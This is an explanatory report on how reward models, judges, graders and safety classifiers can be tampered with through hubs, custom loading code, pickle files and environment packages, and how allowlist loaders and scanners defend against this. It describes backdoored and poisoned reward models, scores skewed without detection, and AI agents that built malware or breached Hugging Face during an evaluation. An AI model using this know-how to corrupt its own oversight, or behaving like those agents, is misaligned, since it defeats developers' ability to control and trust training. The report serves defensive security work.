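# Integrity threats to reward models and other oversight components distributed as executable artifacts

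## What reward models and other oversight components do, and what it means to tamper with one

An oversight component is a model or program used to judge another model. Some score a model's answers during training, and others select training text or the answers that reach users. Developers build some in-house and download many others from a *model hub*, a public site where anyone can publish models. The best-known hub, Hugging Face, held 3.27 million public model repositories when researchers at Malspark scanned it in late November 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Someone who tampers with a downloaded component may gain some control over the machine that loads it or over the behavior of the model it judges.

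### The training loop

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from scores. The model under training is the *policy*. One round goes like this:

1. The training program takes a prompt from its stock, say a question about a rental contract.
2. The policy writes a response, and usually several.
3. An oversight component gives each response a score, the reward.
4. The program adjusts the policy's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

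The round repeats many thousands of times with new prompts. The developer's goals enter the loop only through the score at the third step, and no later step corrects a wrong score.

The score may come from a *reward model*, a trained model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number. People mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training pushes the reward model to give that response the higher number. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of OpenAI's InstructGPT, where reward modeling came after the model had learned to copy ideal responses and before reinforcement learning. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out that scores from the standard kind of reward model can be compared only between responses to the same prompt, so a user who sees a 3.1 has no outside standard to compare it with.

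When a program can check the answer, developers use a *grader*, which is ordinary code that computes the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives unit tests for software and exact-match answers in mathematics as typical cases. Graders often come bundled with tasks and tools in a package called an *environment*. A *judge* is a language model prompted or trained to score or compare other models' answers. Developers use judges for cases that a fixed rule handles badly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the correctness of a proof as an example, since a correct proof can take many forms.

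The learned components are the weaker ones even when nobody has tampered with them. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, reward models pick up irrelevant features such as length, and judges are overconfident and sensitive to the order of the options. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models when it trained R1 to reason, partly because of cost and *reward hacking*, in which the policy finds ways to score well without doing the task. But most alignment tasks have no exact checker, so developers use learned scores for them.

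Oversight components are also used outside the training loop. A *safety classifier* labels text as allowed or disallowed. A developer can run one over the data before training and drop what it flags, then use the same classifier after release to block answers before they reach the user. After training but before release, judges and graders score the model on a set of tests. A developer who uses the same judge for training and for these tests learns little from the tests, because the model has already adapted to that judge's errors.

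### What a release contains

While a model runs, its weights sit in memory as large arrays of numbers. *Serialization* saves an object in memory, such as these arrays, to a file, and *deserialization* rebuilds the object from the file. The file format matters for security because loading a file in pickle, Python's general serialization format, can run functions specified in the file, whereas the safetensors format holds only arrays of numbers and a plain description of them.

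A reward model needs more than its weights to work. A release usually includes a configuration file, which specifies the model's size and structure, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes. Many releases have a *chat template*, a small script that formats each prompt before the model receives it. Some include *custom loading code*, Python files that run on the user's machine to build the model. An *artifact* is any distributed file or package that makes up a component.

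Changing any of these parts can change the result. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, note that an adapter, a small add-on set of weights, can change behavior while the base weights stay the same, and that a tokenizer can alter how a model splits up dangerous strings. The tokenizer risk is serious for a safety classifier. Even if its weights are exactly those its maker trained, it may miss a forbidden phrase that has been split into unfamiliar pieces. Checking only the largest file in a release can therefore miss these changes.

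### Integrity and secrecy

An artifact has *integrity* if it is exactly what its rightful maker released. In information security, integrity is grouped with confidentiality, which means keeping things secret, and availability, which means keeping them running. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives stolen model weights as its example of a confidentiality failure and a backdoored model as its example of an integrity failure.

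Theft and tampering call for different remedies. If someone steals a private reward model, its owner loses a trade secret, and the thief can study which bad answers it overrates, but the owner's copy still scores answers as before. If someone alters the reward model, training goes wrong for the owner and for everyone else who downloads it. An openly published component has no secret to steal, so encryption would protect nothing. Its users need a way to verify that they received the right bytes. A *signature* is a cryptographic proof that the holder of a key vouched for exact bytes. A *provenance attestation* is a signed statement of how, from what and by whom an artifact was produced.

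Banerjee and Aarne treat poisoned training data as the main route of attack on frontier models. They rank direct edits to the weights lower because a developer can detect crude edits by comparing the model with its saved checkpoints and training records. Someone who downloads a finished reward model can't make that comparison, because they have only one copy and no records. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about attackers replacing the whole model, and they recommend detecting this with checksums, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's bytes.

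### Who could alter an artifact

A publisher can tamper with a component before releasing it. Checking that the files arrived unaltered won't reveal this, because they are exactly what the publisher released. On November 24, 2026, a new Hugging Face account posted a supposed variant of the Llama language model that was actually a program for stealing credentials. An AI agent had built and uploaded it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day, and that the security firm JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

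Attackers can exploit a trusted publisher's reputation by impersonating it. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, which detects and redacts personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). It is similar to a safety classifier. Within weeks, a copycat repository had reproduced its description almost word for word and added code that installed a credential stealer on Windows machines. The copy reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but describes both figures as almost certainly inflated, so popularity on a hub is poor evidence that an artifact is genuine.

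Someone with a stolen password or access token can publish altered files under the publisher's real name, without needing a lookalike. An intruder at the hub itself could in principle alter many publishers' files at once. In July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face and obtained internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. OpenAI later said that its own models, running in an evaluation with reduced safeguards, were behind the intrusion (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Cisco (2025) lists other weak points between maker and user, including compromised mirrors, forced downgrades to an older version, and artifacts swapped inside an automated build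 system.

Many people run models on modest hardware and want *quantization*, which stores the weights with fewer bits, so third-party volunteers republish popular models in smaller formats. Even a legitimate conversion changes almost every byte, so a mismatch between the copy's fingerprint and the original's doesn't show tampering. Malspark found five malicious models in GGUF, a common format for such copies. They relied on altered chat templates and had 2,428 combined downloads by November 27, 2026.

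The last type of attacker is an insider, who works for the maker and has legitimate access. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders a moderately likely threat, behind nation-states. They also suspect that companies vet the private data used in the later stages of training less strictly than text from the public web. The comparisons used to train a reward model are private data of this kind.

### Code that runs and scores that mislead

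The malicious uploads in these incidents were all meant to run code on somebody's computer, which is one of the two harms that tampering can do. This harm begins when the user loads or runs the artifact, and the code can steal the user's passwords and keys. It has little to do with the model's purpose, since a fake reward model and a fake image generator can carry the same password-stealing malware.

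The other harm requires no hostile code. The component loads cleanly, runs at normal speed and returns plausible numbers, some of which are wrong in a way that suits whoever altered it. Malware scanners look for suspicious instructions, so they have nothing to detect here. Testing the scores, however, would not detect a program that copies passwords in the background. Hostile code on a training machine could also cause this second kind of harm by rewriting scores or weights there.

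None of the artifacts in these incidents was a reward model. One reason may be that corrupting a model's behavior pays poorly compared with theft and ransomware, which is why Banerjee and Aarne leave cybercriminals off their list of likely attackers on model integrity. But the public record is a less reliable guide to skewed scores than to stolen passwords, because slightly skewed scores may go unnoticed. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) calls supply-chain attacks an underappreciated risk to reinforcement learning, and criticizes earlier research on backdoors for assuming attackers with too much access to the victim's training.

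A reward model's scores can also go wrong before the model is packaged as a file. *Poisoning* means altering training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant hidden behavior in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Reward models can be poisoned through the comparisons they are trained on. NIST observes that developers may deliberately collect these from many people. A contributor who consistently marks the wrong answer as better on one subject teaches the reward model to prefer wrong answers on that subject. Accidents can have the same effect, so Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish passive contamination of data from active poisoning.

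A *backdoor* is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. An attacker can create one through poisoning or by changing the weights directly. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so it can pass standard benchmarks. A backdoored reward model would rank ordinary answers sensibly but overrate those that contain the trigger. Users can't rely on further training to remove a backdoor. NIST cites research in which backdoors in downloaded models survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

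### Why the errors outlast the component

A faulty reward model damages the policy it is used to train. Its scores slightly change the policy's weights with every training update, and deleting the reward model afterwards does not undo those changes. A faulty translation model that someone downloads, by comparison, produces bad translations only until the user removes it.

OpenAI has documented an accidental case. From GPT-5.1 on, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.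 Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward did not apply.

The company retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal from training. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it showed another increase although it never launched with the personality. Its training data contained many examples with the creature words, and OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which one model's answers become later training data. The error therefore persisted in a successor after the signal was removed. OpenAI could search its own training records, and by GPT-5.4 the oddity was conspicuous enough for both its staff and its users to notice. A developer who trains against a downloaded reward model can inspect the policy's outputs but not how the reward model acquired its preferences.

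Policies do not learn to exploit every scoring error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in a judge and trained policies against it. The policies learned to exploit biases toward certain words and toward self-praise on both datasets, but did not learn to exploit a tone bias on one dataset or a format bias on the other. The suggested reason is that the favored behavior was rare in those cases. This fits how the training loop works, since a score can only reinforce what the policy already writes occasionally. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) claims more broadly that this kind of training is robust to erroneous rewards.

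That is reassuring about carelessly made components but less so about tampered ones, because random errors don't push the policy in a consistent direction, whereas someone who deliberately altered a reward model would choose an error that does. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five high-quality reward models and found persistent biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as a preference for the styles of particular models. A user who discovers that a downloaded reward model favors something odd therefore cannot conclude from that alone that anybody tampered with it.

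How long a component's errors last depends on where it was used. If a classifier only screens live answers, replacing it stops its errors, though the bad answers it let through have already been released. If it filtered training data, the policy has already learned from text the classifier should have removed or missed text it should have kept, and installing a better classifier later doesn't change what the policy learned.

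## How reward models, judges and graders are packaged and loaded

A *trainer*, the program that runs the reinforcement learning loop, can get its scores from a downloaded reward model, a function in a Python file, a scoring service on another machine or a packaged environment. A developer who uses any of these may end up running code that a stranger wrote.

How much harm that code could do depends on where it runs. Code inside a *process* (a running program) can normally read any file its user account can read, open network connections and change anything in the process's memory. On a training machine, the files may include hub access tokens and saved copies of the policy. Moving the code to a second process on the same machine protects the first one's memory, but the code can usually still read the files. A *container*, which packages a program with its own file system and a restricted view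 of the machine, isolates the code more, and a separate machine isolates it further still.

### Reward models from a hub

ArmoRM-Llama3-8B is a reward model that the open-source project RLHFlow published on Hugging Face in 2024. It adds a scoring part to the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3. Its model card, RLHFlow's *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, lists its score on the reward model benchmark RewardBench as 89.0, compared with 84.3 for GPT-4 Turbo prompted as a judge.

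ArmoRM builds its score in two steps. It first predicts 19 ratings of a response, for qualities such as helpfulness, truthfulness and verbosity. A small additional network, the gating network, then reads the prompt and sets how much each rating counts:

score(x, y) = c₁(x)·r₁(x, y) + … + c₁₉(x)·r₁₉(x, y)

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the response, each r is a rating, and each c is the coefficient that the gating network gives that rating. The coefficients can look strange even in the genuine model. In RLHFlow's example, the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the largest coefficient goes to code complexity.

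The repository's file list, RLHFlow's *ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1*, shows four safetensors files, about 15 GB in all, next to a 7.52 kB Python file called modeling_custom.py. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, has no built-in class for a reward model with this gating network, so RLHFlow supplies one in the Python file. Loading works like this:

1. Transformers reads the configuration file, in which RLHFlow has paired one of the library's general classes with the class in modeling_custom.py.
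2. It checks a setting called trust_remote_code. Hugging Face leaves this off by default and advises users to turn it on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read.
3. If the setting is on, the library downloads the Python file and runs it in the user's own process.
4. The class from that file sets up the model's layers, and the library fills them with the numbers from the safetensors files.

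Both code examples on the model card turn the setting on. The small Python file next to the weights therefore runs with all the access of the process that loads it, even though the safetensors format rules out executable code in the 15 GB of weights themselves. The published file only defines the layers and the arithmetic that combines the ratings into the final score, but an altered copy could change every score without changing the weights. Transformers fetches the newest version on the repository's main branch unless the user specifies another, and RLHFlow's examples don't specify one.

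Developers often run a reward model as a server and send it responses to score, which keeps its code out of the trainer's process. SGLang is a widely used program for serving models this way. According to SGLang's *Reward models*, some reward models may need the same trust_remote_code setting, which lets Python code from the model's repository run in the server process. That process can't directly access the trainer's memory, but it may have access to the same files if both run on one machine. SGLang describes these models as common in content moderation as well as reinforcement learning, so a safety classifier can be loaded this way too.

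### Reward functions in a Python file

Graders are often too task-specific for a library to supply, so training libraries let developers provide their own. In verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning, the developer writes a file path and a function name into the configuration. The loading code in *Source code for verl.trainer.ppo.reward* (Barroyer, 2025) executes the whole file at that path before looking up the named function. Any top-level code in the file therefore runs before verl calls the function to compute a score.

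Developers write many of these files themselves, but a grader copied from another project or a published training recipe is third-party code.

In the 2025 version of verl, computing rewards in a separate worker process was optional. Ding's *Reward Loop*, last updated in February 2026, describes the current default. At the start of a run, verl launches reward workers across all the machines involved and splits each batch of answers among them. Each worker has its own reward manager, the object that holds the reward function. A hostile reward function would therefore run on many machines at once, normally under the same user account as the rest of the training job. One optional manager runs the function in yet another process, which Ding recommends for heavy calculations but doesn't present as a security measure.

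Running the function with no network access would stop it from sending stolen data out, but some honest functions need the network. Ding's first example sends each answer to OpenAI's public interface and reads a score from the reply. Judges that run locally need a connection too. To use one in verl, a developer has to supply a reward function along with the model, and the function does three jobs:

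- It writes the judge's prompt from the question and the policy's answer.
- It sends the prompt over HTTP, the protocol that web pages use, to a router that passes it to the judge's server.
- It extracts a number from the text that comes back.

In Ding's example for school mathematics problems, the function converts the last paragraph of the judge's reply to a whole number, or records 0 if the conversion fails. An error in those few lines would corrupt the rewards even if the judge were perfect. By default, the judge shares processors with the policy and starts scoring only after the policy has finished a batch. A developer can instead give the judge separate hardware so that it can score each answer as soon as the answer is ready. In both arrangements, the judge runs as its own server, outside the trainer's process.

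Barroyer's code also has an option for a sandbox, a restricted space for running untrusted programs, but it applies only to verl's built-in scoring. If the configuration names a custom function, verl runs it directly, and whoever wrote the function has to arrange any sandboxing. ms-swift, another training framework, leaves a similar choice to the developer. Swift's *Reward Model* describes running a judge through a plugin inside the trainer or calling a model service deployed elsewhere.

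### Scoring services on another machine

Some reward models are too large to share the trainer's hardware, or need software that conflicts with it. VeRL-Omni, a companion library to verl for models that generate images and audio, lets developers put such a model behind a network address. VeRL-Omni's *Using an External HTTP Scorer Service*, last updated on September 4, 2026, sets out the exchange for images:

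1. The trainer's side converts each generated image to a JPEG.
2. It packs the image and its prompt into a pickle message and sends this to the service.
3. The service runs its reward model on them.
4. The service sends back the scores in a second pickle message, which the trainer's side reads.

VeRL-Omni can take rewards from any service that implements an interface from an earlier project, flow_grpo. The documentation for VeRL-Omni's stable release in July 2026 describes the same interface.

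The scorer's code stays on the scorer's machine, which gives it far less access than a file that runs in a reward worker. But its replies are pickle messages, which can call functions while a program reads them. VeRL-Omni's *Reward Interface* places the client that reads these replies within verl's reward loop. Unless the client limits what a reply may contain, whoever controls the scorer could run code there. The scorer also reads pickle messages, so it faces the same risk from the trainer. The example address uses plain HTTP, which doesn't encrypt replies or prove which machine sent them, so the developer also has to trust the network between the two machines.

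The September documentation also covers an audio client, which uses JSON, a text format that holds only data, so that route avoids the pickle risk. The client rejects malformed replies and scores that aren't finite numbers, but it still accepts a wrong score if it is finite.

A scorer can also affect training by failing. The image client tries up to three times when a connection drops or times out. If the last attempt fails, VeRL-Omni by default records a score of 0 and continues, although a developer can set it to stop the run instead. Image scores usually lie between 0 and 1, so good images may get the lowest score during an outage.

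### Environments as installable packages

A developer who installs an environment for its tasks often gets someone else's scoring code as well. Prime Intellect, a company that provides computing power and open-source training software, opened the Environments Hub, a public registry for environments, on August 27, 2025. *Environments Hub* (2025) reports that more than 30 researchers and companies had contributed during a private trial the week before. The Hub is also a Python package registry, and Prime Intellect distributes each environment as a *wheel*, Python's standard format for ready-to-install packages.

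Installing a wheel mostly copies files into place, and the package's code first runs when a program imports it. For Prime Intellect's trainer, prime-rl, Prime Intellect's *Environments* suggests importing a new environment to check that it installed correctly, so the code can run before training starts. According to Prime Intellect's *Install & Use Environment*, installation fetches the latest version unless the developer names one, and repeating the command upgrades the package. The same guide gives a command that downloads the source code for inspection.

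Installing an environment also installs the packages it depends on, so reading the environment's source doesn't cover all the code that comes with it. Most environments on the Hub rely on verifiers, Prime Intellect's library for building them. *verifiers 0.4.1* (Brown, 2026), the version of November 3, 2026, requires 21 packages and fixes an exact version for only one. This is normal for a Python library, but it means two developers who install the same version a month apart may run different code. Verifiers itself had six regular releases between July 10 and November 3.

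Since July 2026, verifiers has divided an environment into three parts, described in Prime Intellect's announcement, *verifiers v1*. The *taskset* holds the data, the tools and the scoring code. The *harness* is the program the model uses to work on a task, such as a coding agent. The *runtime* is where the attempt runs, such as a local process, a container or a remote sandbox. In the announcement's example, the reward function compares the model's last reply with the correct sum and returns 1 or 0.

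The choice of runtime is a poor guide to where the scoring code runs. Prime Intellect runs each environment in its own subprocess with a pool of workers, separate from the processes that serve the policy. According to the company's description of the architecture, each worker loads both the taskset and the harness, then creates a runtime for each attempt. A remote sandbox contains what the policy does during an attempt, but the taskset's reward function normally runs in the worker, outside the sandbox. The worker also controls the servers that relay requests between the harness and the policy. Hostile code in a taskset could therefore be close to the records that become training data.

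There are exceptions. Prime Intellect documents network limits that stay in force through scoring, and containers for the grading program, for tasks in a format called Harbor. It also warns that in the simplest runtime, the local subprocess, one attempt might alter configuration files that other attempts use, and it recommends that runtime only for debugging.

### Environments behind a server

OpenEnv, another system for sharing environments, puts a network connection between the trainer and the grader. Its technical committee includes Meta's PyTorch team, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Microsoft and Prime Intellect, and the project still describes itself as experimental. Each environment has a server, which holds the tasks and computes the reward, and a small client package for the trainer. After each action by the policy, the server returns an observation, a reward and a flag showing whether the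 task is over. OpenEnv's *Core API* specifies JSON for these messages and defines the reward as a number or nothing. Reading a reply therefore doesn't carry the risk of reading a pickle file.

The client package, however, is ordinary Python that runs on the developer's machine. When a developer loads an environment from Hugging Face by name, OpenEnv finds the running server and installs the client from the environment's repository. OpenEnv's *Auto-Discovery* shows the prompt that appears first, which warns that this will execute code from the internet and defaults to "no". A developer can skip the prompt with a trust_remote_code argument or an environment variable. An unattended training job has nobody to answer the prompt, so it needs one of these settings unless the client is already installed.

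The developer also chooses where the server runs. OpenEnv's *Getting Started*, which gives 0.4.2 as the latest stable version, shows a server hosted on Hugging Face, a container started from a downloaded image, and a local process with no container. Using the hosted server keeps the grader's code off the developer's machines, but its operator could change the grader during a training run, and the developer would have no new file to notice or inspect.

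The table below compares these routes.

| Route | Third-party code that runs | Where it runs and with what access | What the developer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model loaded from a hub, such as ArmoRM | The Python loading file, if the developer enables custom code | The process that loads the model, with that user's files and network access | The publisher, the hub and the version fetched that day |
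| Reward model served by SGLang | The same kind of file, for models that need it | The server process, without direct access to the trainer's memory | The publisher, the hub and the scores returned |
| Reward function in verl | The whole Python file, then the named function for each answer | Reward workers across the training machines, with the training job's files and network access | The file's author and, if the function calls a judge, the judge |
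| VeRL-Omni image scorer | The scorer's own code, and possibly functions named in its pickle reply | The scorer's machine for its own code; the trainer's side for anything in the reply | The scorer's operator and the network in between |
| Environments Hub package | The taskset, including reward functions, and all dependencies | Environment workers, normally outside the sandbox that holds the policy's attempt | The package's author, the authors of its dependencies and the registry |
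| OpenEnv environment | The server with its grader, and the client package | A container, a local process or a hosted server for the grader; the developer's machine for the client | The client's publisher and the server's operator |

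## Pickle files: how opening a model can run code, and what loaders, scanners and safer formats do about it

PyTorch has long used pickle to save models. A PyTorch file on a hub usually ends in .bin, .pt or .pth, and in the current format it is a ZIP archive with a pickle inside. Anyone who downloads a reward model or safety classifier in this form has to open the pickle to get the weights, and opening it can run code that the uploader chose.

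### Why reading a pickle can run code

A pickle file holds instructions for building data, such as a list of numbers, and Python follows them in order, whereas a JSON file only describes the data. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) counts 68 kinds of instruction. Most are trivial, such as appending an item to a list, but six can lead Python to run code.

Honest files need some of those six, because Python often can't rebuild a complex object from plain values alone. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, give the example of a class for arrays of weights that relies on a helper function to read its numbers. Saving and loading such an object works like this:

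1. On saving, Python calls a method that the author of the class wrote for this purpose. The method returns the helper function and the arguments it needs.
2. Python writes the function's name and the arguments into the file.
3. On loading, Python looks up the function by name and places it on the stack, a pile of values that the instructions work on.
4. A later instruction calls the function with the stored arguments and puts the result on the stack.
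5. When the instructions end, Python returns the object on top of the stack.

A pickle file can name any function in Python's standard library or in any package on the machine, including functions that start other programs, so an attacker doesn't have to find a bug in Python. Security researchers have warned about this publicly since 2011, but removing the feature from Python would break legitimate files.

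The call happens during loading, before the program has a model to examine, so a check on the finished model comes too late. Even a load that fails with an error may already have run the attacker's code, which has the same access as the process that opened the file. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes code that changes a model in memory as it loads, so comparing the stored weights with the originals does not reveal the change. A pickled reward model could therefore give wrong scores even though its file contains the correct weights.

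Several other Python formats build on pickle and share the problem. One is joblib, which developers often use to save models from scikit-learn, a library for simpler statistical models. A small text filter saved with joblib can therefore carry the same risk as a large reward model.

### Malicious files found in public

In 2024 the security firm JFrog reported that 95% of the malicious models observed on Hugging Face were PyTorch pickle files. Ohayon and colleagues cite this figure as their reason for focusing on pickle.

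In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) estimated how common such files were. They loaded 12,973 of the hub's models in a container and recorded which functions and system operations each one used. Their tracer flagged 86 files, and a manual check found that 14 were malicious, or roughly one model in 900. Nine of the 14 opened a connection that gave a stranger control of the machine's command line. The other five did things like open a web browser or print a boast, and their makers were probably just trying out the technique. The 72 false alarms came from programs that briefly opened a connection to the machine they were running on.

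In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs described two more malicious models, which Hugging Face's scanner had not marked as unsafe. The firm had reported them on January 20, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and improved the scanner. Neither model imitated a popular one, and ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new method than an active campaign.

Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, describes four PyTorch files under one suspicious account. The files Rapid7 analyzed downloaded and ran a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the machine from elsewhere. Hugging Face was already showing a warning about them. Two of the files were 495 bytes and another was about 1.6 kB, far too small for a working model, so checking the file sizes would have revealed the problem. But an attacker can also put malicious code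 in a complete model that works normally.

In another case, someone uploaded a file posing as Alibaba's language model Qwen2 to Hugging Face on March 27, 2026. The researcher halaali198 reports in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* that none of the site's scanners flagged it. halaali198 alerted Hugging Face three days later, and the model has since been taken down.

These uploads could harm anyone who downloaded them, but an attack at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, targeted model training. The PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki cites the incident in *BC-Breaking Change* to demonstrate the danger, saying that an intern attacked training on a large cluster, partly by inserting code into *checkpoints*, the copies of a model that a training program saves as it runs. Scanning downloads from a hub would not have helped, because the files came from inside the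 company.

Public counts of malicious uploads are small for a hub with millions of models, but they include only those that somebody noticed. The counts may also be growing, since Kellas and colleagues cite a study in which the rate of such uploads to Hugging Face rose fivefold in a year.

### Loaders that allow only certain functions

A restricted loader still follows a pickle's instructions, but it calls only functions on a list of permitted ones, called an *allowlist*. The best-known example is PyTorch's weights-only mode, which permits only the few functions needed to rebuild plain arrays of weights.

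PyTorch introduced the mode as an option in 2022. It became the default in version 2.6, released on January 29, 2025, according to *Weekly Project News*. The change broke some existing programs. Files that contain only weights load as before, but a file that stores an entire model object now fails unless the user turns the mode off. If a file stores more than weights but less than an entire model, the user can add functions to the allowlist one at a time, guided by the error messages. Kellas and colleagues object that users must work out for themselves which functions are safe.

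The loader can also have flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes a flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that let a malicious file run code even when the developer had turned on weights-only mode. The April 2025 entry rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. PyTorch had already fixed it in version 2.6, which also made weights-only mode the default.

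A second flaw became public in January 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) explains that in versions before 2.10.0, a specially made checkpoint could corrupt the loader's memory and potentially run code. An allowlist may not stop this kind of attack, because a memory error may let an attacker run code without calling a forbidden function. OSV's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.8. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation as of January 30, 2026, in an assessment included in the MITRE record.

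Updating PyTorch fixes both flaws, but many people get their software from distributors that update slowly. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian Linux releases, bookworm and trixie, as vulnerable to the second flaw. The trixie package is version 2.6.0, which has weights-only mode on by default but still needs the fix.

The more common difficulty is that weights-only mode rejects honest files. Kellas and colleagues measured how often this happens:

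1. They listed the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month that offered models only as pickles. There were 4,553.
2. They took the 1,500 most popular and traced which functions each pickle would call, without running it. This worked for 1,426 repositories.
3. They compared those functions with PyTorch's allowlist.

In 219 repositories, or 15.4%, at least one file needed a function that weights-only mode blocks. People downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in the last month of the study. Many of the blocked functions came from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. Ohayon and colleagues cite the result as 15% of files on Hugging Face, which overstates it because the sample contained only popular repositories with no safer format, and a repository counted even if only one of its files needed a blocked function.

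When a library's models fail to load, its maintainers may turn the protection off for everyone. The maintainers of flair, a library for labeling words in text, did this, so a flair model with over a million downloads loads without restriction unless the user intervenes.

### PickleBall's separate list for each library

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to load more honest files without giving up the allowlist. A single list for all of PyTorch has to be short to be safe. PickleBall instead works out a list for each type of model from the source code of the library that made it:

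1. The user names the library and the class of model they expect, such as flair's class for labeling words.
2. PickleBall reads the source code of that class without running it. If the class has a special method for rebuilding its objects, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns.
3. Otherwise it permits the class itself, then adds the types of all its parts to a queue.
4. It treats each class in the queue the same way until none are left.
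5. While a model loads, a replacement for Python's pickle module enforces the finished list.

PickleBall keeps separate lists of what a file may import and what it may call. In the tests, the import lists had 767 to 1,816 entries, but a file could call only 61 to 64 functions. The import lists are less dangerous than they look because importing a function doesn't run it.

Some harmless models contain leftovers from training, such as settings for a program that nobody will use again. An analysis of the library's source code may miss these. PickleBall replaces each one with an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. This allowed 17 of the 18 flair models to load and work.

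The test collection had 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious models. PickleBall and weights-only mode both blocked every malicious model, but PickleBall loaded 201 of the benign ones (79.8%) and weights-only mode loaded 157 (62.3%). PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to produce the list for each library, and enforcing the list added a median of 1.75% to the time spent reading the pickle.

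PickleBall's advantage came entirely from four libraries: flair, PyAnnote for audio, and two versions of the image recognition system YOLO. Weights-only mode loaded none of their 95 models, and PickleBall loaded 46. On the other 12 libraries, which include the text classification libraries pysentimiento and tweetnlp, weights-only mode loaded every model, while PickleBall failed on two. PyTorch's weights-only mode may therefore be enough for a safety classifier built in a similar way, and it needs no extra setup.

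The perfect blocking score also warrants some caution. Previous studies had already identified 82 of the 84 malicious models, and nobody designed those files to get past PickleBall. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions to cause harm, though they know of no such attack. They also edited the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand because their analysis tool couldn't read all of it.

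Ohayon and colleagues add that PickleBall trusts the library's source code, so if someone tampers with that code, PickleBall will permit the attacker's functions too. The objection is correct but limited, because anyone who uses a tampered library runs the attacker's code anyway.

An allowlist works best when the expected contents are known exactly. The pickle messages from VeRL-Omni's image scorer, for instance, should need little more than lists of numbers, and Python lets developers write a custom loader that rejects everything else. The loader would have to be strict, because researchers have bypassed loosely written ones, but here strictness would rarely block anything useful.

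### Scanners

A scanner inspects a file without loading it and reports whether it looks dangerous. Hugging Face runs several on every upload, including the open-source tools Picklescan and ModelScan and a commercial scanner from JFrog. Most use a *blocklist*, a list of functions that legitimate models supposedly don't need. The scanner identifies the functions a pickle would import and flags the file if any are on the list.

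A blocklist misses any dangerous function that its maintainers haven't thought to include. It also ignores what the file does with a function. For example, attackers can misuse Python's general function for looking up part of an object. Transformers uses the same function in the files where it saves training settings, so scanners flag large numbers of harmless files.

When Kellas and colleagues ran ModelScan on their collection, it missed 9 of the 84 malicious models and wrongly flagged 16 of the 252 benign ones. They also tested Casey and colleagues' tracer, which loads a model and monitors its behavior. It raised no false alarms but missed 40 malicious models, mainly because it didn't treat reading and writing files as suspicious.

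When malicious files are rare, even a false alarm rate of a few percent makes most alarms false, which gives users little reason to take them seriously. Suppose a hub receives 10,000 files, and about 11 are malicious, the proportion that Casey and colleagues found. Ohayon and colleagues report that Picklescan caught 97.2% of the malicious files in the PickleBall collection and flagged 7.5% of the harmless ones. At those rates, it would correctly flag 10 or 11 of the hub's files and wrongly flag about 740, so more than 98% of its alarms would be false. This is close to what Ohayon and colleagues report for Hugging Face, where about 98% of the files marked unsafe are harmless.

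Checking a scanner's warning by hand takes time. Hugging Face flagged the popular flair model as suspicious. To establish that it was safe, Kellas and colleagues reviewed all the model's operations and then read flair's source code to confirm that those operations were expected. Few users will do this for every model they download.

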